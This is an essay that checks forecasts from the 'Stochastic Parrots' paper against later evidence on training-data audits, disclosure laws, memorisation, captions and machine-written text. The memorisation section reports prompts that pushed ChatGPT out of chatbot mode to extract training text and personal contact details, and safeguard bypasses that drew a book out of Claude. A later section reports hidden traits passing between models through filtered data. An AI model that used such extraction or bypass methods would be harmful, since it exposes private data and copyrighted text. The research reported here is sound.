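That definition claims that developers collect text without recording what is in it, and that once the collection is big enough, nobody can go back and find out. Either claim could be true without the other, since a company could refuse to describe a dataset that is easy to search, or publish one too large for anyone to make sense of. Bender and colleagues recommended collecting only as much text as the budget can document, which is the right remedy if the obstacle is size, but a smaller dataset would be just as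 hidden if the obstacle is secrecy.

Later summaries mostly keep the claim about size. In December 2020, MIT Technology Review wrote that the datasets were so large that they were hard to audit, and the Tumblr article of June 2026 calls them "too large for anyone to audit". Gebru's own recent complaint is about her field's conduct. In an interview with Satyanarayana (2026, *Timnit Gebru*), she listed transparency and appropriate documentation among the basic practices that the field does not follow, and did not mention size.

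### C4, a month later

C4, whose word-list filter removed many pages in African American English, contains 156 billion tokens from 365 million web pages. A person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need about 3,500 years to finish it.

In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) used programs to examine C4. They published their first results in April 2021, a month after the Parrots paper. The team included Margaret Mitchell, as well as William Agnew, whom the Parrots paper credits with noticing how C4's word list would affect LGBTQ pages. Most of the team worked at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle. Google had published only the scripts for rebuilding C4, which cost thousands of dollars to run, so the team rebuilt it and put copies online for anyone to download.

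The audit of C4 covered where the pages came from, what the text said, and what the filters had removed. The largest source was Google's patent site. More than a tenth of the patents came from offices that require filings in a language other than English, so many of them had probably been translated by machine. About 51% of the pages were hosted in the United States. India, which has one of the largest English-speaking populations in the world, hosted only 3.4% as many pages as the United States. The team also searched for the answers to published tests, since a model that has already seen the answers can't be fairly tested. In one test that asks models to summarise Reddit posts, nearly a quarter of the correct summaries appeared in C4 word for word.

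Much of this evidence comes from samples. The locations come from 175,000 pages, and Dodge and colleagues concluded from reading 50 pages that many pages removed for mentioning lesbian or gay people were harmless. They also wrote that C4 probably contained personal information and copyrighted text, and left both for others to measure.

In 2023 a second team from the Allen Institute estimated that C4 contained 7.6 million email addresses and 19.7 million phone numbers. In April of that year The Washington Post ranked the websites in C4 by how much text each had supplied, and found b-ok.org, a notorious source of pirated e-books, in 190th place. Several groups were thus able to document C4 after the fact, but it took them about two years, and each found things the previous one had not looked for.

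### Counting and searching

*What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) analyzed ten text collections totalling more than 35 terabytes using two operations, counting and searching. The counting ran on a single machine with 224 processors, and the searching ran on a separate cluster.

To count something, the program splits a collection among the processors, each processor counts its share, and the program adds up the results. Finding duplicate pages would normally require holding every page in memory to compare them, which for C4 would take over 800 gigabytes. The program instead turns each page into a short code computed from its text. Identical pages get identical codes, so it only has to compare the codes. For searches, it uses an index that lists the pages containing each word, like the index of a book.

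About half of the documents in RedPajama, a public imitation of the data behind Meta's first Llama model, were duplicates. Fifteen of 82 test sets had leaked into at least one of the four collections checked, and RedPajama contained one of them, a test of cause and effect, in full. The longest document in two collections was a complete encyclopedia of the social sciences, 28 million tokens long. It came from Books3, a set of pirated books that later came up in court.

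Some of the counts are rough. Elazar and colleagues estimated that the largest collection held 4 billion phone numbers, but a third of the 100 flagged strings they checked there were not phone numbers. They also conceded that even if OpenAI or Google shared its data, "it's unclear where to start understanding it in its entirety".

### Tracing an answer to its sources

Searching can also start from a model's answer. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for the Allen Institute's OLMo models, whose training data is public. The tool finds every passage in an answer that also occurs word for word in the 4.6 trillion tokens the model trained on, more than eleven times the filtered web text behind GPT-3.

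The program lists every position in the training text in advance, in alphabetical order of the words that follow it. To find a phrase, it opens the list in the middle, checks whether the phrase comes earlier or later, and repeats this on the remaining half. A list of 4.6 trillion positions takes about 42 halvings. If the phrase isn't there, one of the entries on either side of where it would be shares the longest opening with it, so the same lookup also finds the longest match. The tool does this from every position in the answer in parallel, keeps the longest and most unusual matches, and shows up to ten source documents for each. An average answer takes about four and a half seconds.

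In one example, OLMo solved a problem from an American mathematics competition, and the tool found one line of the calculation, that there are 210 ways to choose four things from ten, in the post-training data. The match suggests where the model may have encountered that step, but doesn't show that the model copied it. Liu and colleagues warn against treating a match as the cause of an answer.

Word-for-word matching also misses close copies. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested the tool on computer code and reports that, after variables were renamed, it found the source of longer passages much less often than a rival method did. Every new name breaks the match, and the short pieces that remain appear in many programs.

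The size of training data has become less of an obstacle to auditing it. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and Choi (2025) indexed 46 terabytes of web text, about 80 times what GPT-3 trained on, in 50 days on one machine, and they estimate that 75 machines would take 19 hours. Language models now do some of the auditing. In *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (2026), an AI agent investigated the Slovak part of a large web collection by running searches and counts. It found that 5.32% of the collection came from a content farm, a site that churns out pages to attract clicks, which the builders' filters had missed. It also produced tests that anyone can rerun on the next version. Such audits matter most for smaller languages, because the people who assemble these collections can't check each language by hand.

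The strongest example in the critics' favor is an older image collection, 80 Million Tiny Images. Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane, whose work Bender and colleagues cite, found racist and misogynist slurs among its labels. In mid-2020 the MIT researchers who built it withdrew it, explaining that there were too many images, and at 32 pixels across they were too small, for people to check by eye. This fits the Parrots paper's definition of documentation debt. Text is easier to search than tiny pictures, but a search still finds only what someone thought to look for.

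### What developers disclose

In all these audits, somebody had published the data or enough instructions to rebuild it. Nobody has done this for most leading models. The Parrots paper notes that OpenAI had already withheld GPT-3's training data in 2020. OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4 gave no details of how the company had built the dataset, citing competition and safety rather than the dataset's size.

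Researchers at Stanford and other universities score developers on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they make public. The newest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), found that the average score had dropped from 58 in 2024 to 40, and that training data was among the topics on which companies were most secretive. Twenty of the questions concern data, including whether the developer discloses its five largest sources of licensed text and whether any outsider has direct access to the data. IBM scored 95 overall, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14.

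The drop in the average exaggerates the change. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own summary, explains that the researchers rewrote the questions, made several of them stricter and added four companies, all of which could lower the average. But companies also cooperated less, with only 30% of those contacted agreeing to submit a report in 2025, down from 74% in 2024. Companies that let anyone download their models don't necessarily describe the data either. DeepSeek and Alibaba both publish their models' parameters, and they scored 32 and 26.

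IBM's score shows that a company can document its data and stay in business. IBM sells mainly to other firms, which may demand to know what they are buying. As a group, companies that sell to businesses scored highest in the index.

Disclosing training data can also create legal risk. In February 2023 Meta published a table of the sources for its first Llama model, which included Books3. In July several authors sued Meta for copyright infringement and relied on that table. Llama 2 came out later the same month, and its report described the data only as a new mix from publicly available sources. Meta has not said that the lawsuit was the reason, and it had probably written the report before the authors sued. Still, the lawsuit gave later developers a reason to disclose less.

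### Disclosure laws

Article 53 of the European Union's AI Act now requires developers of all general-purpose models, including LLMs, to publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form, which the Commission calls a "common minimal baseline". Developers must list the main public datasets, describe licensed, scraped, user and machine-made data, and say how they removed illegal content. For scraped text, they must name the top 10% of websites by the amount collected, or 5% for smaller firms, according to PYMNTS.

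The rule has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until August 2026, and developers have until August 2027 to comply for older models. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports an exhaustive search that had found five summaries by 12 January 2026. None came from a major developer, although several major developers had released new models by then. On 24 August 2026, three weeks after the Commission's enforcement powers began, the EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The January count therefore shows how developers behaved before the Commission could fine them, and may be a poor guide to what they will do now.

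California has a similar law, in force since January 2026. It requires only a high-level summary, so an illustrator who wants to know whether Grok learned from her drawings may find the name of a dataset but not a list of works. xAI sued to block it, partly on the ground that its data is a trade secret. On 18 November the company asked an appeals court to overturn a judge's refusal to suspend the law, and the court had not ruled ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

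Even a developer who fully obeyed both laws would tell the public where the text came from but very little about what it contains. Nobody could find C4's leaked test answers or phone numbers from a list of websites. The laws would help a newspaper find out whether a company copied its archive, which is largely what the European lawmakers intended.

### What came out in court

Copyright suits have revealed more about undisclosed training data than disclosure laws have, because judges can order companies to hand over documents. Evidence in the authors' case against Anthropic showed that it had downloaded more than seven million pirated books, though it did not train on all of them. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training Claude on books was fair use but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 a book. Evidence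 in the case over Meta's Llama models included messages between employees about downloading books from LibGen, a pirate library. Meta won that case on fair use, given the arguments those authors had made.

The OpenAI litigation revealed that training data had been deleted, a problem that neither half of documentation debt quite covers. OpenAI's 2020 description of GPT-3's sources listed two collections called Books1 and Books2, each making up 8% of the training mix, without explaining what they were. Court papers unsealed in 2024 showed that OpenAI had deleted both in 2022. The Authors Guild's lawyers believed the collections contained more than 100,000 published books. OpenAI said it had deleted them because it no longer used them, but auditors now can't examine them to find out what GPT-3 was trained on.

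The same litigation also shows that outsiders can search a secret dataset once a company gives them access. In autumn 2024 OpenAI let The New York Times's lawyers use two machines to search its training data for the newspaper's articles. They had spent over 150 hours searching when OpenAI's engineers erased some of their results, apparently by accident. The work was slow and frustrating for reasons other than the size of the data.

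### LAION

The worst harm traced to an unexamined dataset involves images. LAION, a German non-profit run largely by volunteers, collects links to images on the web and their captions for training image generators. In August 2021 it released LAION-400M, a dataset of about 400 million image-caption pairs.

Birhane, Prabhu and Emmanuel Kahembwe examined LAION's dataset within weeks of its release. When they searched it for ordinary words for women of particular nationalities, they got pornography. *Multimodal datasets: misogyny, pornography, and malignant stereotypes* (October 2021) reported images of rape, pornography and racist slurs. It also criticised LAION for using an OpenAI model called CLIP to keep only pictures that matched their captions, because CLIP's biases affected which pairs were included. For an official portrait of the astronaut Eileen Collins, CLIP scored a caption about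 a smiling housewife in an orange jumpsuit higher than one about an astronaut.

Google trained its image generator Imagen partly on LAION-400M. In May 2022 it cited the paper's findings and gave the data as one reason for not releasing Imagen to the public. By then LAION had released LAION-5B, which has 5.85 billion image-text pairs, more than fourteen times as many as LAION-400M. Stability AI and its partners trained Stable Diffusion, which anyone can download, on parts of LAION-5B.

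In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B included links to child sexual abuse images. Without looking through the pictures, he started with entries that LAION's own software had rated as almost certainly unsafe and compared them with databases of known abuse images using digital fingerprints, short codes like those Elazar's team used to find duplicate pages. He found 3,226 suspected entries, and outside organisations, chiefly the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, confirmed about a thousand. The true number was probably higher, since many links no longer worked and fingerprints can only identify images already reported.

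That is about one entry in 1.8 million. A researcher who inspected 10,000 entries at random would have had about a 0.5% chance of finding one. Elazar and colleagues had analysed the captions of LAION's English part two months earlier, but their counts could not have revealed these entries either. Finding them took someone who suspected they were there and had access to the fingerprints.

LAION immediately took both datasets offline. In August 2024 it published a cleaned version without 2,236 links that child-protection groups and Thiel had identified. Around the same time, the company Runway removed its copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from the site where most people downloaded it. These removals did not affect copies people had already downloaded.

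The case supports nearly all of the critics' claims, but not the claim that auditing is impossible. LAION collected far more than its volunteers could check, and kept collecting after outsiders warned them. But Birhane's team and Thiel could find the material only because LAION had published its links, and Thiel also relied on labels that LAION had added. Companies that scrape the same web in private may have the same images, and outsiders cannot check them against the fingerprints.

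### Getting the data out of the model

In a rarely quoted passage of the Parrots paper, Bender and colleagues also warned that users can prompt very large models to output specific information from their training text, including personal details, and that collecting such details does harm even if they were already public. They cited a December 2020 study in which Nicholas Carlini and colleagues had GPT-2 write 600,000 passages, used statistical clues to pick out 1,800 that looked memorised, and confirmed that 604 were word-for-word copies of training text. Some contained people's names, phone numbers and email addresses. Larger versions of GPT-2 had memorised more.

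In November 2023 a team including Carlini showed that ChatGPT still retained memorised training text, although post-training had appeared to fix this because chatbots rarely recite documents when asked. The team used an unusual kind of prompt that made ChatGPT stop responding like a chatbot. For about $200, they recovered more than 10,000 passages of training text, including real people's contact details. OpenAI then blocked that kind of prompt.

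Recent research has mostly used books, because anyone with a copy can check the result. In 2025 A. Feder Cooper and colleagues gave open-weight models 50 tokens of a book and calculated how likely they were to produce the next 50 exactly. Llama 3.1 70B was more likely than not to do this for 42% of the first Harry Potter book, but it had memorised very little of most other books. The figure for Harry Potter was only 4.4% with a first-generation Llama of nearly the same size, which Meta had trained on about a tenth as much text. The number of parameters can't explain that gap, which probably comes from the amount of training text and how often the book appeared in it.

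In January 2026 Ahmed Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues reported the same experiment on four commercial chatbots from 2025, asking each to continue the book from its opening. They recovered about 77% of it almost word for word from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70% from Grok 3, without trying to bypass their safeguards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced about 96% after they bypassed its safeguards. GPT-4.1 produced 4% before refusing to continue. Safeguards evidently vary a great deal between companies, and they keep memorised text out of the output without removing it from the model.

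A model can't memorise most of its training text, though. John Morris and colleagues estimated in 2025 that models like GPT can memorise about 3.6 bits per parameter. That is about 32 gigabytes for Llama 3.1 70B, which was trained on roughly 60,000 gigabytes of text. Even if the text were compressed, the model could store well under 1% of it. Models mainly memorise text that appears many times in the training data, such as famous books, standard licences and popular speeches. An ordinary person's phone number that appeared on one page is much less likely to be memorised than Harry Potter, though GPT-2 had memorised some text that appeared in only one document.

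Memorised text also helps auditors identify training data that developers keep secret. If a chatbot recites a whole novel, its developer can hardly deny having trained on the novel, or at least on long quotations from it. In November 2025 a Munich court used this reasoning against OpenAI after ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of well-known German songs. For text that a model doesn't recite, researchers look for subtler signs, such as the model assigning a passage an unusually high probability. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) combines many weak signals across a long document or a whole collection, and limits how often the test wrongly identifies text as training data. Combining the signals matters because Michael Duan and colleagues found in 2024 that tests on single short passages barely beat guessing.

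### Grades

| Statement | Specificity (0–4) | Falsifiable by December 2026 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers will leave their training datasets undocumented | 2 | Partly | Borne out for most leading models |
| The datasets will be too large to document afterwards | 2 | Partly | Partly borne out |
| *The Tumblr article's version:* the datasets were too large for anyone to audit | 2 | Yes | Not borne out |
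| Larger models give up more of their training text | 2 | Yes | Partly borne out |
| *Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021):* LAION-400M contains pornography, images of rape and racist slurs | 3 | Yes | Borne out |

Bender and colleagues get only modest credit for warning that datasets would go undocumented, because GPT-3's data was already secret when they wrote. They also expected the main obstacle to be that datasets were too large to document. Instead, some companies stopped describing their data while the tools for searching it were getting faster and cheaper, and OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons.

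The grade for "too large to document afterwards" depends on what counts as documentation. Researchers have answered particular questions, such as whether a book, a test or a known abuse image is in the collection, at 80 times GPT-3's scale. But nobody has produced a thorough account of everything in a web-scale dataset, and under that stricter definition the withdrawal of 80 Million Tiny Images supports the critics. The Tumblr article's wording, "for anyone to audit", is false under either definition, because a single team's successful audit disproves it.

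The claim that larger models memorize more came from Carlini's results on GPT-2. It holds for models of different sizes trained on the same text, but the two Llama models are nearly equal in size and differ tenfold in how much they memorized.

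## Specific forecasts that later summaries leave out

Training text can be out of date as well as undocumented. In the Parrots paper, Bender and colleagues wrote that even large companies probably could not retrain their models often enough to keep up with changes in society. The five warnings in the June 2026 article do not include this one or the paper's remarks about automatic captions, machine-written text in later training sets, essay-writing services, extremist recruitment or languages such as Dhivehi.

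Most of these remarks are easier to score than the famous claims, because release dates and caption error rates can be checked, while people may never agree on whether a model understands anything. Several of the remarks also name a comparison, such as human captioners. A few are as vague as anything else in the paper, and there is little evidence on those.

### Retraining and old values

Social movements change how people talk. As the Black Lives Matter movement grew, Wikipedia's editors covered shootings of Black people more fully and more quickly, and went back to write about earlier cases. A model trained before such a change keeps the older way of describing things. Bender and colleagues called this risk "value-lock". Because of the computing cost alone, they wrote, it "likely isn't feasible for even large corporations to fully retrain" the models often enough. They thought further training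 on carefully chosen newer text might help.

Developers now publish the date when a model's training text ends. The dates below come from Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, its pages *Claude Fable 5* and *Claude Fable 5.1*, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The date for GPT-5 comes from the marketing site Temso.

| Model | Released | Training text ends | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
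| Claude Opus 3 | March 2024 | August 2023 | 6 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | September 2024 | 10 months |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | January 2026 | 4 months |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | June 2026 | 2 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | April 2026 | 4 months |

Fable 5.1 came out twelve weeks after Fable 5, with five more months of training text. Full retraining happens less often. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and its next fully retrained base model in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5*, with at least five other models in between. Yet GPT-5.2's training text ended eleven months later than GPT-5's, so OpenAI evidently had a way to add newer text without full retraining. Fourteen months between full retrainings is slow compared with the news, but it is fast compared with a social movement such as Black Lives Matter, which began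 in 2013 and held its largest protests in 2020.

A late cut-off date doesn't guarantee up-to-date views. Ai2 (2025), the Allen Institute for AI, describes research by Jeffrey Cheng and colleagues showing that a model's stated cut-off often doesn't match its knowledge of a given topic, partly because even a recent web crawl includes outdated pages. *LLMLagBench* (2025) reports that several models have more than one partial cut-off, possibly from separate stages of training. A model's training text therefore probably mixes attitudes from many years, as *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities* (2025) points out.

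Three studies have used the World Values Survey to test how current the models' picture of public opinion is. The survey has asked people in many countries about religion, family and politics every few years since 1981. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, found that GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 agreed best with the latest survey. They suggest this is because the people who rate answers in post-training hold present-day views, and because social media has made recent text easier to collect. But they made this comparison only for countries whose opinions the models already matched well.

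Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, asked four models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, to predict how people in 40 countries had answered ten core questions. When the prompt gave no year, the predictions fitted the latest survey best on average. But within individual countries, the survey closest to the predictions was on average 4.5 years older than the latest for Gemini and 7.0 years older for Claude.

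These lags are weak evidence that the models are stuck in a particular past. Lag is measured back from the latest survey, so prediction errors can make a model look outdated but never ahead of its time. Daryani and colleagues used three surveys for 26 of the countries and four for the rest, so picking a survey at random would give an average lag of between 1.1 and 1.2 surveys. Claude's lag was 0.97 and Gemini's was 0.67, which suggests that the models can only vaguely place a country's views in time.

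Giving the year in the prompt hardly helps. In *ChronoCulture*, Saha, Khurana and colleagues (2026) asked six models to predict how people in a country answered the same survey question in an earlier and a later year. They tested 10,360 pairs of years across 72 countries, using a second long-running survey as well. In 80% to 87% of cases where opinion had shifted noticeably, both of a model's predictions were closer to the real answers from the same one of the two years. For example, Canadian attitudes to abortion changed markedly between 1999 and 2022, but Llama 3.3 predicted much the same answers for both years.

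Bender and colleagues expected old values to be "less-inclusive", but the evidence partly contradicts this. Daryani and colleagues found that three of the four models placed countries higher than the survey did on its scale for tolerance, gender equality and participation. The fourth, Gemini, showed no bias either way. Opinion also doesn't always become more inclusive over time. The share of Bangladeshis who called army rule "very bad" fell from 70% in 1996 to 39% in 2018, so a model that reflected 1996 opinion would overstate the country's current opposition to army rule.

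The best support for value-lock comes from *Do language models practice what they preach?* (2024), which examined models' use of gender-neutral English, such as "congressperson" and the singular "they". When asked for "correct" or "natural" language, the models wrote much as they did when asked to reflect conservative values. This is close to what Bender and colleagues described, although the models date from 2024 or earlier. Web search, which ChatGPT gained in 2023, lets a chatbot report recent events, but a request for natural-sounding English is unlikely to trigger a search.

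### Captions

In a footnote, Bender and colleagues wrote that automatic captions could not yet replace human ones and "likely may never be good enough" to do so. They added that in some contexts, Deaf communities prefer human captions together with a sign-language interpreter.

Engineers usually measure speech recognition by its word error rate:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Here S is the number of wrong words, D the number of missing words, I the number of extra words, and N the number of words the speaker said. If a speaker says a 30-word passage containing "TikTok" and the caption has "tick tock", that counts as one wrong word and one extra word, so the error rate is 2/30, or 6.7%, though most readers would barely notice the mistake.

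Regulators in Britain and Canada use a score called NER instead. Trained assessors compare the captions with the broadcast, weight each mistake by how serious it is, subtract the total from the number of words, and express the result as a percentage of the number of words. A perfect caption scores 100, and 98 or more counts as good. The assessors also check punctuation and whether the captions show who is speaking, which the word error rate ignores. The FCC, the US communications regulator, added quality requirements to its television captioning rules in 2014 but set no minimum score.

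Thompson, Waller and colleagues (2026), in *Are Caption Metrics Broken?*, compared the two kinds of captions at Gallaudet University, which mainly serves deaf students. They showed 216 regular caption users, 13% of them hearing, clips from live American television. Each clip had either its original captions or automatic ones from AppTek, a company that supplies broadcasters. The captions appeared either in time with the speech or with a realistic delay. The delay was typically 7 to 12 seconds for broadcast captions and was set at about 2 seconds for automatic ones.

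| Measure | Broadcast captions | Automatic captions |
|---|---|---|
| Mean word error rate | 33.8% | 17.2% |
| Mean NER score | 95.3 | 94.3 |
| Clips with an NER score of at least 98 | 11 of 70 | 4 of 70 |
| Mean rating from 1 to 7, no delay | 5.09 | 5.20 |
| Mean rating from 1 to 7, with delay | 3.66 | 4.81 |

With realistic delays, viewers clearly preferred the automatic captions to the broadcast ones. Broadcast captions often left out whole stretches of speech, while automatic ones lacked speaker labels and got unusual names wrong. The word error rate makes the broadcast captions look worse than they were, because it counts every missing word as an error even when a captioner has shortened a sentence sensibly. Participants who identified as deaf favoured automatic captions less strongly than those who were hard of hearing.

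Speech recognition may also have produced some of the broadcast captions. Thompson and colleagues think people wrote most of them, but they could not check, because American broadcasters have increasingly replaced human captioners with speech recognition over the past decade, prompting what the researchers call a storm of complaints. Their comparison covers live television, where captioners have no time to correct themselves. Human captioning is still the standard for recorded programmes, and the researchers used human-checked captions as the correct version for scoring.

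Neither kind of caption came close to professional quality on most clips, so the footnote was right that automatic captions are often poor. But its question was whether they are good enough to replace human captions, which depends on how good the human ones are. Automatic captions are good enough on live American television, judging by viewers' ratings.

Officials are already considering replacing more human assistants with software. In *Internet-Based Telecommunications Relay Service Modernization* (2026), the FCC asked for comments on using speech recognition in calls where a human assistant now passes messages between a deaf person and a hearing one. Another FCC proposal, described in the Benton Institute's *FCC Proposes New Rules for Captioned Phone Calls*, would set separate payment rates for fully automatic captions and for captions made with a human assistant. Brehm (2026) supports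 a bill that would require human-generated captions for official federal communications. He works for the National Court Reporters Association, whose members would get the work.

People can also correct automatic captions as they appear. *Communication Access Real-Time Translation Through Collaborative Correction of Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) tested such a system, and its deaf and hard-of-hearing readers rated the corrected text understandable.

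In 2024 Allison Koenecke and colleagues found that Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, invented phrases or whole sentences in about 1% of the recordings they tested. Whisper predicts its transcript one token at a time, as an LLM does, so the inventions are fluent, and people reading them as captions are badly placed to notice them. Bender and colleagues had described the same problem in machine translation.

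They also wrote that the largest language models were typically too large and too slow for live speech recognition. This was true of the technology in 2021 but has partly changed. In May 2024 OpenAI said that GPT-4o, which processes audio directly, replied to speech in about a third of a second on average. But Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra take only text and images as input, so neither could caption a broadcast from its audio.

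### Machine-written text in later training data

Bender and colleagues warned of a possible loop in which stereotypes in one model's output enter the next model's training text. They did not say that models would get worse overall, and the term "model collapse" came later.

In July 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that language models got worse with each generation when each was trained only on text written by the previous one. They trained a small Meta model further on Wikipedia articles, had it write a dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a prompt about church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

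Rare things disappear first. Suppose a model writes N phrases, and one phrase has a probability of 1/N each time. The chance that it never appears is:

(1 − 1/N)^N ≈ 0.37

So in more than a third of cases, that phrase is missing from the next model's training data and the model is unlikely to produce it, while common phrases survive. Shumailov and colleagues noted that rare events in the data often matter most to marginalised groups, so their result is closer to the Parrots paper than the word "collapse" suggests.

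The experiment threw away all the human text after the first generation, and no developer has a reason to do that. When Shumailov and colleagues kept 10% of the original data in each round, the models deteriorated only slightly. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) then tested what happens if each model trains on all the earlier text, human and machine-written together. For a simple statistical model, they could calculate the result exactly. If each generation's data replace the last, the error after n generations grows in proportion to n. If the data accumulate, it grows in proportion to:

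1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

This sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, however many generations pass. Each new batch is a smaller share of the total, so it adds less error than the one before. Experiments with small language models showed the same pattern.

Machine-written text is reaching the web. The marketing firm Graphite ran an AI-text detector on 65,000 English articles from Common Crawl, the web archive that supplied much of GPT-3's text. It reported in October 2025 that about half of newly published articles were mainly machine-written, and that the share had been roughly level for about a year. Ahrefs, which sells tools for search marketing, checked 900,000 new pages in April 2025. It found some machine-written text on 74% of them, but only 2.5% were entirely machine-written. Detectors make mistakes, and the estimates depend heavily on the definition of a machine-written page.

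Developers also train on model-generated text on purpose. Microsoft reported in December 2024 that 40% of the training mix for its Phi-4 model was synthetic, and another 15% was web text that a model had rewritten. Phi-4 did well for its size, especially on mathematics. But this generated text was chosen and checked, so Phi-4's success doesn't show that it is safe to collect whatever is on the web.

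None of these experiments tests whether stereotypes pass from one model to the next, which was the original concern. The closest evidence is a 2025 study in which Alex Cloud and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it write only lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists then named the owl as its favourite animal over 60% of the time, up from 12%. Filtering the lists for hidden references did not prevent this. But the effect appeared only when both models started from the same or a very similar base model, so text from one company's chatbot may not affect another's in this way.

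Bender and colleagues also asked whether developers could watermark machine-written text to make it detectable. In October 2024 Google published a method that slightly shifts which words its Gemini models choose, in a pattern that software can recognise. The method could help Google keep Gemini's text out of its own training data, but it does not identify text from models that don't use it.

### Essays, bots and extremist recruitment

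Bender and colleagues warned that people with "no investment in the truth" of a text could use models to produce large amounts of it. They gave three examples, and the evidence for them varies greatly.

One forecast was that services would write term papers automatically, but general-purpose chatbots made special services almost unnecessary. By April 2024, a year after launching its AI detector, Turnitin, whose software checks student work, had examined more than 200 million papers and estimated that 11% of them were at least one-fifth machine-written. In a 2025 survey of about 1,000 British undergraduates by the Higher Education Policy Institute, 88% had used AI for assessed work and 18% had put AI-generated text directly into it. The students had no obvious reason to exaggerate, while Turnitin's figure depends on a detector that can flag human writing as AI-generated.

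Teachers often fail to notice when AI has written a student's work. Peter Scarfe and colleagues at the University of Reading submitted exam answers written by GPT-4 under the names of 33 invented psychology students. The markers, who did not know about the experiment, failed to flag 94% of the answers and on average gave them better grades than those of real students.

The warning about social media bots described something that had already happened. A footnote cites a GPT-3 bot that someone ran on Reddit in 2020. Larger examples followed. In 2023 Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer identified 1,140 Twitter accounts that seemed to post text from ChatGPT, many of them promoting cryptocurrency sites. They found the accounts because some had accidentally posted ChatGPT's refusals, so they would have missed networks that avoided this mistake. In May 2024 OpenAI said it had stopped five covert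 political campaigns that used its models, and that none had gained a meaningful audience as a result.

Bots can nevertheless be persuasive. For four months from late 2024, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on a Reddit forum where users reward arguments that change their minds. In a draft, they reported that these comments changed minds three to six times as often as human ones. The forum's moderators complained that nobody had consented, and the researchers did not publish the study. The forum's users also come there to be persuaded, unlike most people on social media.

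The example of extremist recruitment is the most alarming of the three and has the least evidence. Drawing on McGuffie and Newhouse, Bender and colleagues imagined an extremist group filling a message board with invented members, so that a newcomer would feel "among many like-minded people". McGuffie and Newhouse had tested only what GPT-3 could write. Extremists do use generative AI, and by 2023 Tech Against Terrorism had collected thousands of items made with it, including propaganda images. But no one seems to have documented anyone joining a movement because of a forum full of invented members. Such a case would be hard to discover, and extremist groups may have had enough real members to keep their forums busy.

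In the nearest known case of a chatbot encouraging political violence, Jaswant Singh Chail broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow on Christmas Day 2021, intending to kill the Queen. He had told his companion on the Replika app that he was an assassin, and it replied that it was impressed, but no group had deployed the chatbot to recruit him.

There is also evidence that the same technology can work against extremist beliefs. Thomas Costello and colleagues (2024) told GPT-4 Turbo to argue with about 2,200 Americans against a conspiracy theory each of them believed. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. The Parrots paper didn't discuss the possibility that a chatbot might talk people out of such ideas.

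### Barriers to entry and unserved languages

Bender and colleagues wrote that financial costs "erect barriers to entry", limiting who can contribute to the research and which languages benefit from the best techniques. As an example, they cited a tiny improvement in English-to-German translation that cost $150,000 in computing.

Costs have since risen far beyond that. Altman said training GPT-4 cost more than $100 million. In 2024 Ben Cottier and colleagues estimated that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016 and would pass $1 billion by 2027. According to Stanford's AI Index, companies produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, and universities produced very few.

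The barrier is lower for people who want to use or study a model without training one from scratch. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. Anyone with enough hardware can adapt or inspect those open models, including universities that cannot train a leading model themselves. GPT-3's weights were never public. The Chinese company DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run for its V3 model, released in December 2024, at about $5.6 million. That excludes earlier experiments and buying the chips, so a newcomer could not have built V3 for that price.

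Of the two languages the paper names, Dhivehi has only a few hundred thousand speakers, but Google Translate has supported it since 2022. Sudanese Arabic has tens of millions, but Meta's 2022 translation model left it out, even though the model covered 200 languages and several regional kinds of Arabic. Dhivehi is the Maldives' official language and has its own script, newspapers and schoolbooks. Sudanese Arabic is mostly spoken, and educated speakers usually write in standard Arabic. The amount of written text therefore seems to matter more than the number of speakers or the cost of training.

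No developer seems to have built a large model mainly for either language, but multilingual models now support many smaller languages. In June 2024 Google used its LLM PaLM 2 to add 110 languages to Google Translate, raising the total from 133 to 243. Most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages remain unserved.

Support is also unequal among the languages that models do handle. Aleksandar Petrov and colleagues showed in 2023 that the same text can take up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another. Developers usually pay for these models by the token, so an app can cost far more to run in a small language than in English.

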